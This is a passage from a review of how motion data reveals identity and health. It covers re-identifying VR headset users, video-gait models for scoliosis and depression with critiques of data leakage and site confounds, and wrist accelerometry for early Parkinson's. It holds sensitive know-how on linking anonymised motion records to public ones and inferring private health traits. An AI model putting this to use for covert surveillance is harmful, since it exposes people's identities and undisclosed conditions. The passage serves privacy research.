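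Other studies also found that accuracy fell over time, but by different amounts. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023) lists earlier results of 95–98% with almost no delay, 63% after at least three days and 42% after a week. These results come from different tasks and numbers of people, so they do not form a single curve. Frizzo and colleagues cite a field study in which accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time. There is little evidence for longer gaps, though Miller and colleagues describe one study that found lower accuracy after 7 to 18 months.

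Headset motion therefore identifies people across sessions more reliably than the Wi-Fi signals in *MultiGait*, which were almost useless for this. An attacker who also used height and arm length, which barely change in adults, might identify people after long delays more accurately than Miller and colleagues did.

### Age, sex and health from the same movements

The recordings that identify a player can also be used to guess personal details. Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players about their background, income, habits, body measurements, eyesight, disabilities, and mental and physical health. They compared the answers with the players' recordings, using 50 two-way distinctions such as old or young. A model could consistently make more than 40 of these distinctions from head and hand motion.

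This shows that movement in a game carries a wide range of personal information, but it is weaker evidence that a model can accurately infer that information about any one person. Nair and colleagues aimed to show with statistical confidence that the information was present, and a model can pass that test while making many mistakes. For measurements such as height, they usually left out people in the middle of the range, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. The health information came from the players themselves, not from medical records.

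Age can confound guesses about a wearer's other traits, as it can guesses about illness. Surma and colleagues used a week of step counts to separate people under 55 from older people, and men from women, with an AUROC of 0.78 for each. They reached 0.65 for education, but a model they had trained to predict age predicted education almost as well (0.64), because older participants tended to have less education.

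Headset motion sensors can pick up some bodily signals more directly, by registering tiny vibrations of the face and head. *When VR Meets BCI* (2026) cites studies that used these vibrations to estimate breathing rate, heartbeat and blood pressure, and notes that the main software platforms let apps read the sensors without restriction. An app that collected such readings repeatedly could build up a record of the wearer's health, though the readings are not diagnoses.

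Researchers have studied how to identify headset wearers from their motion far more than how to infer their health. In their 2026 review, Ibragimov and colleagues found 62 papers that demonstrated ways to extract private information from headset motion. Of these, 49 dealt with recognising people and 8 with health or vital signs.

### What removing names does and doesn't achieve

Organisations often call a dataset anonymous once they have removed names and addresses, but others may still be able to identify the people in it. The researcher Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts, using his postcode, date of birth and sex. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* puts the chance that her match was correct at 77%, rising to 99.8% if the records had also listed his number of children. Motion data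 can be another identifying detail, and people can't easily change how they move.

For headset users, the second record may already be public. More than 100,000 people have uploaded movement recordings to BeatLeader, where anyone can download them (Ibragimov and Ragan, 2026, *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?*). Changing a username or avatar doesn't prevent a match, because the movements stay the same. A match may reveal only another username, but even that can cause harm. Ibragimov and colleagues give the example of a thief who has the password to one account, uses motion data to find the victim's other accounts, and tries the same password there.

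The main reply to these warnings is that the experiments give the attacker unusual advantages. Most of them, like the camera tests, include the right person among the candidates, which is called a closed-set design. Suppose a clinic publishes anonymous headset recordings of 200 patients, 10 of whom also have BeatLeader accounts. A system that always returns the closest match would produce 200 usernames, at least 190 of them wrong. Accepting only very close matches might remove many of these errors, but rank-1 accuracy does not measure how many.

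In these studies, the attacker also usually has recordings from the same kind of sensor, often made during the same activity. Each participant in Miller and colleagues' study kept the same headset throughout, which the researchers say can make identification easier. The clinic's patients might be doing balance exercises with a different headset. None of these studies tested whether a wrist recording can be matched to headset motion.

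This reply is weaker when the attacker knows who is in the dataset. An employer knows which workers joined its wellness programme, and a company that sells both a watch and a health app may hold two recordings from the same sensor. Even when two datasets only partly overlap, the mismatch does not always give much protection. Na and colleagues repeated their test with a quarter of the people in each dataset missing from the other, and allowed the model to answer "no match". It was still right for 90.5% of adults, although the researchers expect accuracy to drop substantially as the overlap shrinks.

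Other details left in a dataset can do as much to identify the wearer as the motion data. When Na and colleagues reduced each person's activity to daily totals, they could match only 0.2% of adults from the totals alone, but could still match 87% from the totals and the six personal facts together.

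## What can video of a person walking reveal about their health?

Researchers have retrained models designed to identify people by their silhouettes so that they detect illness instead. For scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, such models scored up to 97% on the first large dataset. The same designs scored 74–78% on a newer dataset that used different people for training and testing. Colour video raised accuracy to 84%, though part of the gain may come from where each person was filmed. Studies have also found signs of depression, frailty and neurological disease in video, mostly under favourable conditions, with cooperative people walking one at a time past a camera set up for the purpose.

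### From naming people to classifying spines

Doctors diagnose scoliosis when an X-ray shows a sideways curve of more than 10 degrees. In *Gait Patterns as Biomarkers*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues report that about 5% of schoolchildren in China have it, often without early symptoms. To test whether video could identify these children without requiring them to undress, the researchers built a dataset called Scoliosis1K from video of 1,493 corridor walks by 1,050 pupils at a Chinese middle school. Experts physically examined each pupil and, without using the videos, labelled them positive, neutral (borderline) or negative.

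The researchers built their model, ScoNet, with the software that Fan and colleagues had published for identifying people by their gait. It follows much the same steps as GaitBase, except that its last layer picks one of three diagnoses.

A second version, ScoNet-MT, also keeps the triplet loss, so it learns to tell walkers apart as well as classify their spines. This raised accuracy from 51.3% to 82.0% when most of the training walks were negative for scoliosis, and ScoNet-MT reached 95.2% with a more even mix. Training the model to identify people therefore seems to have helped it detect scoliosis.

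The scoliosis model ScoNet-MT correctly classified 357 of 419 positive walks (85%) and 202 of 204 negative ones (99.0%), according to Zhou and colleagues' breakdown of the results. These counts don't support the 99.0% they report for sensitivity, the share of scoliosis cases the model catches. A sensitivity that high would beat the 84.4% they cite for the usual school test, in which a child bends forward.

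Ye, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Silhouette-based Gait Foundation Model*, used one design, FoundationGait, to identify people and assess their health. They first trained it on 2.36 million unlabelled walks, including the supermarket footage in Gait3D, to match pairs of clips cut from the same walk. They then fine-tuned it for each task by training it further on labelled examples. A large version identified 79.3% of the shoppers in Gait3D, and a smaller one correctly classified 97.3% of the Scoliosis1K test walks.

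Learning from unlabelled walks was not enough for FoundationGait to detect scoliosis well. When Ye and colleagues trained only a new final layer and left the rest of the network unchanged, accuracy was at most 73.5%. The owner of a gait-recognition system would therefore still need recordings of people with known diagnoses to turn it into a good health detector, but wouldn't need a new kind of camera.

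Zhou and colleagues chose silhouettes partly to anonymise the pupils, although silhouettes can also identify people. Hiding a person's appearance doesn't necessarily hide their health. In *Privacy-Preserving Abnormal Gait Detection Using Computer Vision and Machine Learning*, Naz, Prasad and colleagues scrambled images with a special lens, extracted skeletons from them and could still classify walks as normal or abnormal.

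### What happened when the models met new people

The design of Scoliosis1K may have made high scores easier to reach. Its 176 positive pupils contributed 493 walks, nearly three each, while almost every negative pupil contributed one. Zhou and colleagues divided the walks into a training set and a test set, but they don't say whether they kept all of a pupil's walks in the same set. If some pupils appeared in both, a model could recognise them and repeat the diagnosis it had learned. A network adapted from gait recognition should be especially good at recognising them, because gait recognition identifies people by how they walk.

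Researchers call this problem data leakage. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) say that it affects many datasets in the field, and they built a scoliosis dataset called ScoliGait to avoid it. They tested models on 300 adolescents who were not in the training data and had been diagnosed by X-ray. ScoNet-MT detected only 2–9% of the scoliosis cases, depending on the mix of cases used to train it.

Chen and colleagues' own system combines video with joint measurements and written descriptions of typical scoliosis gaits. It found 41% of the scoliosis cases and classified 70.0% of all participants correctly. That accuracy is no better than answering "no scoliosis" for everyone, which would have been right 70.7% of the time in a test group of 88 people with scoliosis and 212 without. The reported results fit those group sizes, but the paper's table of participants has the two numbers the other way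 round.

Researchers at the University of Hong Kong, who took part in that study, also report much better results. HKU's *School Scoliosis Screening with Just a Smartphone* gives 79% accuracy and 84.5% sensitivity against X-rays. In *ScoliDetect*, Chen, He and Cheung (2026) report an AUROC of 0.972 on a school-screening group excluded from the training data. This wide range for one condition suggests that the results depend heavily on who is tested and how doctors diagnosed them, as well as on the model.

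### Scoliosis5K

Peng, Wang and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Scoliosis5K*, in November 2026. Their collection has 4,998 corridor walks from nine sites, under 3,010 participant identifiers, and pairs every silhouette with a colour image. They excluded everyone they could match to Scoliosis1K. The labels come from clinical screening, and the recordings have no accompanying X-ray measurements.

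The researchers evaluated models on 988 of these people: 537 negative, 289 neutral and 162 positive. They divided the group into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They kept all of a person's walks in the same part, so memorizing individuals could not raise a model's score.

| What the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always answering "negative") | 54.4% |
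| Silhouettes only, ScoNet-MT | 73.7% |
| Silhouettes only, FoundationGait | 77.8% |
| Still colour images, one per clip | 82.8% |
| Colour video, silhouettes and still images | 83.8% |

FoundationGait was the best of the silhouette-only models, but it and ScoNet-MT both scored about 20 percentage points lower than on Scoliosis1K. The two datasets differ in several ways, including the mix of diagnoses, so leakage may explain only some of the drop. Silhouette-only models still did far better than always guessing the largest group, so body outlines contain information about the screening result or something associated with it.

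The full system scored 83.8% overall but did worse on the people whom screening is meant to find. It identified 68.5% of the positive participants, and about a third of those it labelled positive were negative or neutral. Positive participants made up 16% of the group, several times their share in an ordinary school, so a larger share of the system's positive results would be false in a school.

Movement seems to contribute little to detecting scoliosis from video. A model that saw only one still image from each clip came within a percentage point of the full system, so most of the useful information is visible in posture or appearance. Skeleton data also fit this pattern. In *Pose as Clinical Prior*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how far each pair of joints, such as the shoulders or hips, was tilted or off-centre, averaged over the walk. A skeleton model guided by these measurements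 reached 86.0% on Scoliosis1K, compared with 82.0% for ScoNet-MT. A camera might therefore detect scoliosis in someone standing in a queue.

### Site, clothing and build

A model can also classify people correctly by cues unrelated to their spines. Four of the nine Scoliosis5K sites lacked at least one of the three categories (positive, neutral and negative), and parts of the background remained visible in the colour images. If one hospital contributed only positive and neutral patients, for example, a model could use the hospital's corridor to rule out "negative".

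Peng and colleagues checked for this by comparing only people who were filmed at the same site and had a similar number of recordings. The AUROC for identifying positive participants fell from 0.943 to 0.819, and the average for the three categories fell from 0.950 to 0.879. The recording site, or something that varied with it, probably explains part of the result but not all of it. The 0.819 is uncertain because only 2,365 pairs of people qualified for the comparison.

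The study has no experiment that isolates the effect of clothing. Colour images show how a garment hangs, which could be a sign of a twisted trunk. They also show what kind of garment it is, which would be misleading if patients at a clinic dressed differently from pupils at a school.

A model could also rely on sex and build. Positive participants weighed 43.7 kg on average and 69% were female, compared with 51.1 kg and 50% in the negative group. Matching people by site does not remove these differences. Such cues might still improve a real screening programme, because girls are more likely to have the condition in these datasets, but a model that relies on them reveals less about any one person's back.

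### Depression, frailty and general health

Depressed people tend to walk more slowly, slump more and move their heads up and down less. In *Towards More Efficient Depression Risk Recognition via Gait* (2023), Ren, Tao and colleagues tested whether these differences are visible in silhouettes alone. They filmed 1,227 volunteers aged 18 to 25 walking along a six-metre path with a coat, without one and with a backpack. The senior author, Yongzhen Huang, is affiliated with Watrix.

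On 396 people whom the model had not seen before, it was right 79.4% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.80. Three features of the study make that figure look better than it would be in everyday use:

- Two questionnaires supplied the labels, and the researchers kept only people who scored high on both or very low on both. They left out everyone in between, who would be the hardest to classify.
- About half of the participants were in the at-risk group, whereas depression affects around 4% of people worldwide.
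- Women made up half of the at-risk group but only 31% of the comparison group. Someone who guessed from sex alone, which silhouettes reveal well, would have been right about 60% of the time.

The model also detected severe cases more reliably than moderate ones. It gave most people with severe scores about a 70% probability of depression. People with moderate scores split into two clusters, one with similar probabilities and one with much lower ones. FoundationGait reached 75.1% accuracy on a smaller depression dataset, so the signal is not limited to one set of recordings.

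Frailty shows a similar pattern. *Silhouette-Based Gaitomics for Frailty Assessment in Older Adults* (2026) found that models using silhouettes were best at telling frail people from non-frail people, but were close to guessing when telling the intermediate "prefrail" group from the non-frail. The models in these studies did worst on early and mild illness, where covert inference would reveal the most because an advanced condition is often obvious to anyone watching.

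Gabet, Kohn and colleagues (2026) present the main evidence that movement might reveal less obvious things about health in *A Gait Foundation Model Predicts Multi-System Health Phenotypes from 3D Skeletal Motion*. They used a single depth camera to record 3,414 generally healthy adults in Israel during five tasks, including walking on a treadmill and standing up from a chair. They trained a model to fill in missing parts of the recorded skeletons, without giving it any health data. They then used the model's embeddings to predict 3,210 measurements and answers from the same people's medical tests and questionnaires.

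The embeddings predicted 1,980 of these better than chance. The correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 is perfect, was 0.69 for age, about 0.9 for body mass index and 0.8 for the fat around the internal organs. Since age and weight affect many other measurements, Gabet and colleagues also tested whether movement data improved predictions based on age, body mass index, internal fat and height. It improved some predictions in all 18 groups of measurements (such as liver, sleep and mental health) for men and in 17 for women. It also improved predictions of who had been diagnosed with depression or insomnia.

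Most of these improvements were small. Even among the measures of bone density, where some of the largest occurred, only a few raised the correlation by more than 0.15. An improvement of that size can be useful to researchers comparing thousands of people but add little to what they can infer about any one person. The results also come from a single population and type of camera, and Gabet and colleagues leave ordinary video to future work. But they found that a person's embeddings stayed recognisable across repeat visits, so the same list of numbers contained information about the person's identity and some information about their health.

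### Could a general-purpose model do this?

All of these systems need labelled patient data and someone who can train a model. A vision-language model, which takes images and a written question and answers in text, could remove both requirements if it could already interpret gait. Anyone with a video of a neighbour walking could then ask a chatbot what was wrong with the neighbour.

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *A Tri-Modal Vision–Language–Biomechanics Framework for BioGait-VLM Interpretable Clinical Gait Assessment*, tested two such models, without further training, on sorting clips into eight classes, including normal gait, Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and muscle disease. The models were right 32.5% and 21.9% of the time, and neither correctly identified a single case of any of the four named diseases among the classes. Both models were very small, with one and two billion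 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so these results are weak evidence of what the largest models of late 2026 could do.

BioGait-VLM, the researchers' own system, reached 68.1% accuracy. It starts from the smaller of the two general models and adds a module that tracks changes between frames. It also estimates joint angles and gives them to the language model as text. Without these two additions, accuracy was still 60.0%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from training a simple final layer on 915 labelled clips. That training requires only modest expertise and a small number of patients.

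Accuracy varied greatly by condition. The table uses the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most cases of a condition and is usually right when it reports one. TSN is an older video network that the researchers retrained on the same clips.

| Class | BioGait-VLM | TSN |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord compression in the neck | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Parkinson's disease | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Muscle disease | 36.4% | 47.6% |
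| Cerebral palsy | 35.3% | 12.1% |
| Normal gait | 31.8% | 0.0% |

The top row is suspicious. Spinal cord compression causes subtle changes that doctors often miss, yet TSN identified it perfectly while getting only 37.1% of all clips right. The researchers filmed every patient with this condition in one hospital corridor with a fixed camera, while the other classes came from a public collection of web videos. A model could therefore identify the condition by recognising the corridor. Without those clips, BioGait-VLM's accuracy would be roughly 60%. The low score for normal gait also matters because most people filmed by public cameras are healthy.

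For Parkinson's, the F1 scores measure only how well a model distinguishes the disease from the other classes. Judging how severe the disease is, or whether it has worsened since last year, is harder because the model has to detect small changes in the same person's walk.

### How far this is from CCTV

None of these studies tested disease detection on real surveillance footage. The closest are the web videos in the BioGait-VLM test, which people filmed in many places, but somebody chose to record and label those walks. Training for FoundationGait included supermarket footage, but all of its health labels came from controlled recordings. To test a disease model on shoppers, a researcher would have to find out which of them were ill. That would be difficult and, without the shoppers' consent, hard to justify.

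Some differences between a clinic and a shopping centre may matter less than they appear to. Surveillance cameras usually hang high, but Ren and colleagues' model was only about one percentage point less accurate with cameras at 3.5 metres than at 2.5. Passers-by may be in view only briefly, but Peng and colleagues' system reached 82.1% from a single clip of 24 frames, compared with 83.8% from 20 clips. A model can also still work on people carrying backpacks, provided its training data includes such people.

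Other differences are probably more serious. In Scoliosis1K, pupils walked along a corridor between 1.4 and 4.2 metres from the camera for about 20 seconds. In the ScoliDetect study, if several people were in view, the software analysed whoever was closest to the centre of the picture. In a crowd, people hide one another's legs, and the person in the centre keeps changing. A new site also changes the background, lighting and camera angle. Identification accuracy roughly halved when researchers moved a system between the supermarket and the public area. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their system at a site that contributed no training data.

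Ordinary video may also be too imprecise to measure small changes in how someone walks. *Can a single ordinary video camera measure how you walk*, a summary from the Canadian MSK Rehab Research Network, describes a study in which four cameras filmed 46 healthy adults walking on a treadmill while wearing a suit of motion sensors. A model learned to predict the suit's readings from video. From the best camera position, it estimated the positions of body parts to within about 3 centimetres and joint angles to within about 4 degrees.

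That is impressive for a single camera, but the errors in the overall walking score were larger than the smallest difference that matters clinically. The model also smoothed out some of the variation between steps, which could hide a subtle problem. Errors were larger for people whose clothes were loose or blended into the background, although the researchers did not set out to test clothing. A shop's camera would probably do worse, since it has a fixed angle and films people in winter coats. The same errors would make it hard to follow the slow progression of Parkinson's from occasional footage, though averaging many recordings of one person might reduce them.

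Radio sensors could perhaps be used where cameras are unwelcome, such as in a bedroom. In *MultiGait*, radar and Wi-Fi could hardly recognise people after a few months, but monitoring a patient who lives alone doesn't require recognising them. A sensor that timed someone with Parkinson's crossing the same room every morning might show a decline, or show when their medication wore off. Diagnosing a stranger by radio would be much harder. A model trained on signals from patients in one building and healthy people in another could learn the difference between the buildings instead of signs of the disease.

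## What can motion data from phones and watches reveal about health?

Phones and watches can record a person's movement all day, and the largest studies of movement and illness use wrist-worn sensors. In UK Biobank, a British research cohort of about 500,000 people, participants later diagnosed with Parkinson's disease walked more slowly and took fewer steps, on average, years before their diagnosis. Models can use a week of wrist data to rank people by their risk of the disease far better than chance. But most of the people these models flag in a general population don't have the disease, and one set of models did much worse on patients from other studies. For many other conditions, movement data improves only modestly on predictions based on age, sex and weight.

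### A week of movement and years of records

Parkinson's disease develops for years before doctors can diagnose it, a period called the prodromal stage. By the time of diagnosis, most patients have lost 50–70% of the dopamine-producing cells in the affected part of the brain.

*Wearable movement-tracking data identify Parkinson's disease years before clinical diagnosis* (Schalkamp, Peall and colleagues, 2023) looked for signs of prodromal Parkinson's in UK Biobank data. Between 2013 and 2015, 103,712 participants wore an accelerometer on one wrist for a week. The researchers then used health records up to March 2021 to identify who had Parkinson's. They counted people as prodromal if their diagnosis came more than two years after the recording, and as diagnosed if it came earlier.

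Both groups moved less between 7 am and midnight than healthy people of the same age and sex. The researchers found no similar reduction before diagnosis in people with dementia, depression, osteoarthritis or dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions. They trained fairly simple models on age, sex and accelerometer measures of movement and sleep. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for 113 future and 153 diagnosed cases.

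| Compared with | Future cases | Diagnosed cases |
|---|---|---|
| An equal number of healthy people, matched by age and sex | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| About 33,000 people from the general population | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall is the share of ill people whom the model flags. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision as the threshold for flagging people loosens until the model flags everyone who is ill.

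Suppose a model ranks ten people by risk, and the two who are ill come first and fourth. Precision is 1 out of 1 at the first patient and 2 out of 4 at the second, so the average precision is 0.75. Now suppose there are 80 healthy people instead of 8, with scores spread in the same way, so that 20 of them rank above the second patient instead of 2. Precision at the second patient is now 2 out of 22, and the average precision falls to 0.55. The AUROC is 0.875 in both cases.

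A random ranking gives an area equal to the base rate, which is 0.5 in the matched comparison but only about 0.003 for future cases in the general population. The score of 0.07 is therefore about 20 times better than chance, while 0.78 is only about one and a half times better. But 0.07 is still low in absolute terms. Averaged over stricter and looser thresholds, about 93 of every 100 people flagged would not receive a diagnosis during the study.

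The AUROC does not show this problem. In *Transition dynamics modeling of pre-trained accelerometry representations for time to diagnosis*, Xie, Xue and Wang (2026) tested a newer model on UK Biobank participants, 383 of whom later developed Parkinson's. Its AUROC, averaged over several follow-up periods, was 0.86, but its precision-recall area was 0.05.

Movement data were nevertheless more informative than any other data Schalkamp and colleagues tested. In predicting future cases in the general population, the models using genetic data, blood tests and early symptoms such as constipation each had an area of 0.01, and the model using lifestyle data had an area of 0.03. Those models also included age and sex, so these two factors alone can't explain the result from movement.

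### Fewer steps and slower walking

Average acceleration over a day combines walking with cooking, typing and all other movements. In *Real-world gait changes preceding Parkinson's disease diagnosis*, Pelicioni, Waller and colleagues (2026) used software that picks out the walking and estimates its speed, regularity and arm position. They applied it to data from 73,413 UK Biobank participants, 314 of whom were diagnosed with Parkinson's after wearing the sensor. Maximum speed in the table is the speed a person exceeded only 5% of the time.

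| Time from recording to diagnosis | People | Steps per day | Maximum walking speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 72,980 | 6,370 | 149.3 |
| 81–119 months | 81 | 5,585 | 146.3 |
| 61–80 months | 77 | 5,397 | 148.9 |
| 41–60 months | 78 | 4,719 | 145.1 |
| 1–40 months | 78 | 4,043 | 144.4 |
| Already diagnosed | 119 | 4,212 | 144.4 |

People close to diagnosis took fewer steps than people already diagnosed, perhaps because treatment helps patients move. Future patients also tended to swing their arms less. In the 40 months before diagnosis, they walked with a natural arm swing 86.8% of the time, compared with 90.7% for people without a diagnosis. Pelicioni and colleagues note that a still arm is not necessarily a sign of disease, since healthy people also hold an arm still while using a phone.

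Each participant wore the sensor for only one week, so the rows cover different people and don't track anyone's decline over time. The figures are also raw averages, and future patients were more than six years older than the others and more likely to be men. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, step counts were clearly lower only in people within five years of diagnosis.

Acquah, Creagh and colleagues (2025), in *Daily steps are a predictor of, but perhaps not a risk factor*, also found that the link between daily steps and Parkinson's weakens with time. Among 94,696 UK Biobank participants, each additional 1,000 steps a day was associated with a 17% lower risk of a Parkinson's diagnosis in the first two years. Beyond six years, the risk was only 4% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. If inactivity caused the disease, the link should probably have lasted longer. The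 researchers therefore regard low activity as an early sign of Parkinson's and probably not a cause.

### From an average difference to a guess about one person

A real difference between group averages can still reveal little about any one person. Researchers often express the size of such a difference as Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread within each group. In the last 40 months before diagnosis, future patients had a maximum speed on average 4.9 cm/s lower than people without a diagnosis. The spread was about 9.4 cm/s, so d was 0.52.

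If speeds in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d can be converted into an AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula comes from pairing a random person from each group and subtracting the future patient's speed from the other person's. The differences form a bell curve centred d units above zero. Its standard deviation is √2 units because both people's speeds vary. Φ(d/√2) is the share of pairs in which the future patient is slower.

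Dividing 0.52 by 1.41 gives 0.37, and Φ(0.37) is about 0.64. Someone who compared a random future patient with a random other participant, and guessed that the slower walker was the future patient, would therefore be right about 64% of the time.

Age explains part of even that modest result. The future patients in this group were on average 68.3 years old and the comparison group 61.8, which gives a d of about 0.96 and an AUROC of about 0.75. These two figures are approximate because UK Biobank recruited within a limited age range, but picking the older person would clearly work better than picking the slower one. Daily steps do about as well as age, with an AUROC of 0.76. For a single measure to reach 0.90, d would have to be about 1.8, so the average future patient would have to be slower than 96% of other people.

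Models do better than this by combining many weak signs, some of which also reveal age. Adding each person's age and sex to Xie and colleagues' model barely raised its AUROC, from 0.855 to 0.857, presumably because the model had already extracted much of that information from movement.

### The same models on other patients

Schalkamp and colleagues said their study's main limitation was that they had not tested the models on other groups. *Wearable Movement-Tracking for Prodromal Parkinson's Disease Detection* (Kahl, Schalkamp and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2023 models to two smaller cohorts, one British and one German. The models had separated future Parkinson's patients from matched healthy people with an AUROC of 0.72 in UK Biobank, but this fell to 0.62 in the British cohort and 0.59 in the German one.

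Kahl and colleagues suspect that many of the "future" patients in UK Biobank were already ill when they wore the sensor. Zolfaghari, Kouchache and colleagues (2025) compared the dates of Parkinson's diagnosis in UK Biobank's health records with the dates participants reported themselves. Of 786 people with both, 97% reported a date earlier than the recorded one, typically by five to seven years. A man whose records show a diagnosis in 2018 might therefore have been diagnosed in 2012. If he wore the sensor in 2014, a model that picked him out would have detected a disease he already had.

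The 2023 study partly guarded against this error by using the earliest date from any source, including participants' own reports. That helps only for people who had reported a date, and Zolfaghari and colleagues had both self-reports and records for about a fifth of the 3,979 cases they examined. Schalkamp's team responded in *Comment on "Delayed disease onset report in UK Biobank"* (2026), and Kouchache, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) replied. Pelicioni and colleagues and Acquah and colleagues also relied on UK Biobank's records, so the same error could make the early signs they found look earlier than they were.

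Late recording may not explain the whole drop. The patients in the British and German cohorts had REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which people act out their dreams, rather than Parkinson's. Nearly 90% of people with the form studied here develop Parkinson's or a related dementia, but some never do, and others may have been many years from their first symptoms, so disease may be harder to detect in them. Both cohorts were small, and only the drop in the German one was statistically significant. The researchers also lacked 5 of the 81 measurements the models were built to use, and they point out that daily routines and ways of getting around differ between countries.

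Other research does little to settle the matter. *Digital biomarkers derived from wearable and portable devices in prodromal Parkinson's disease* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published up to August 2026. In 27 of them, the participants had REM sleep behaviour disorder or a similar high-risk condition. Most studies compared groups at a single point in time, and few followed people until some developed Parkinson's. One of those few followed 696 people in Germany, only 16 of whom developed the disease.

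Whether a model detects prodromal or early clinical disease may not matter much for privacy. Someone who already has a diagnosis may not have told an employer or insurer, and a model that detected the disease from their watch data could reveal it.

### How much of the signal is walking?

Much of what wrist sensors can reveal about Parkinson's disease seems to come from movements other than walking. Williamson, Telfer and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Parkinson's Disease from Wrist-Worn Accelerometry in the U.K. Biobank*, compared 202 people with the disease with 178 who had no movement or sleep disorder. They analysed walking separately from periods when the wrist moved only slightly, as it might when someone is sitting. Walking alone gave an AUROC of 0.69. Slight movements alone gave 0.84, and adding walking raised that only to 0.85.

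Movement during sleep can also be informative. When Xie and colleagues ranked their model's features, one of the most important was how often a person woke from light sleep during the night, which another model had estimated from wrist movement. Someone who takes off their watch before a walk but wears it in bed could therefore still provide useful data.

The choice of wrist can also matter, because Parkinson's usually begins on one side of the body. Williamson and colleagues describe an earlier study of 25 patients and 25 healthy people in their own homes. When the researchers analysed walking, a sensor on the more affected wrist gave an AUROC of 0.75, while one on the less affected wrist gave 0.49, no better than guessing. People who don't know they are ill can't choose the more affected wrist, though some will wear their watch on it by chance.

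Some much higher figures come from tests that people perform deliberately. Johnson, Kantartjis and colleagues (2024), in *Wearable Sensor-Based Assessments for Remotely Screening Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease*, gave iPhones and Apple Watches to 82 people with early Parkinson's and 50 without it. Participants tapped the screen, held their arms still, walked for a minute, sustained a vowel sound and did memory tasks. A model combining these tasks distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.92.

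That result is weak evidence about incidental inference because it uses voice and cognition as well as movement, and an ordinary app can't collect such data unless its user cooperates. The patients also wore the watch on their more affected wrist, while the healthy participants wore it on their non-dominant wrist. Each round of testing used only about 13 people, a tenth of the participants.

### From a list of possibilities to models of the whole day

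Researchers were warning about accelerometers well before the large Parkinson's studies appeared. In 2019, Kröger and colleagues collected evidence from experiments, commercial products and patents on what others could infer from accelerometer data. The Weizenbaum Institute's summary of their work lists health, body features, age, gender, personality, emotional state and even text typed on a device. At the time, some researchers still described accelerometer data as "not particularly sensitive". *A Survey of Privacy Vulnerabilities* (2021) extended the review to other sensors in phones and watches.

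These reviews are better evidence of what might be inferred than of how accurate the inferences are. A patent, for example, shows that somebody hopes to infer a trait, but not that the method works. Many of the systems they cover infer only one thing each. Newer studies use foundation models, which learn general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled data and need only a small additional model for each new question.

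Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, built a model called Sensori using recordings from 122,640 people in Britain, China and the United States. Sensori converts each minute of wrist acceleration into a list of numbers, averages these over five-minute blocks and relates the blocks to one another across the day. It produces a single embedding of 768 numbers for each day. The researchers first trained it, without any health information, to fill in hidden blocks and to give two days from the same person more similar embeddings than days from different people.

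The second of these tasks is close to what an identification system is trained to do. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, the median similarity was 0.94 between two days from the same person and 0.61 between days from different people. The researchers wanted a stable description of each person's health, but the same stability could help someone link records from the same person. These medians do not show how often the closest match among thousands of people would be correct.

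A simple model identified a person's sex from Sensori's embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.996 in the four cohorts. With age, sex and body mass index added as inputs, it distinguished smokers from non-smokers with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91.

The results for disease were more modest. The researchers added movement data to a model that already used age, sex, body mass index, ethnicity, drinking and smoking. This significantly improved detection of 52 of 102 existing conditions and worsened it for three. Among the 52, the median gain in AUROC was 0.06 and the largest was 0.24. Movement data also improved prediction of 26 of 87 future conditions, with the largest gains for neurological and psychiatric disorders. All the disease tests used UK Biobank data, so any late recording of diagnoses could also affect predictions of future illness.

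These gains measure what movement data adds for a doctor who already has the patient's basic details. A company with only the movement data would learn more from it than the gains suggest, because it could also infer sex and approximate age. It could also have a much longer recording. Sensori's health predictions improved, with diminishing returns, as the researchers combined up to six days of data, and a phone may store years of it.

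### Step counts alone

An app may be able to make guesses about health from step counts, without raw acceleration data. Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, trained a model called StepFM on 141 million minutes of step counts. They tested it on 21 conditions and compared it with a much simpler statistical model that used 99 hand-chosen features, such as daily totals and periods of inactivity. The table gives the AUROC for some conditions and the average for all 21.

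| Condition | StepFM | Simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Heart failure | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Stroke | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| High blood pressure | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Sleep disorder | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Depression | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Memory or cognitive problems | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The simpler model was nearly as accurate as StepFM on most conditions, so an organisation with labelled step data would need little expertise to get similar results. All the models Wu and colleagues tested tended to do well on the same conditions. The researchers conclude that accuracy depends mainly on how closely a condition is related to physical activity, and less on the model's design.

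Age could account for much of the accuracy, since diabetes, heart failure and stroke are more common in older people and step counts also reflect age. Wu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a model that used only age and sex, so it can't show how much step counts add beyond those two factors.

Step counts make it harder to recognise someone, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the counts still contain information about health, either directly or through age. The researchers nonetheless call step data "inherently privacy-preserving".

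### Depression, dementia and frailty

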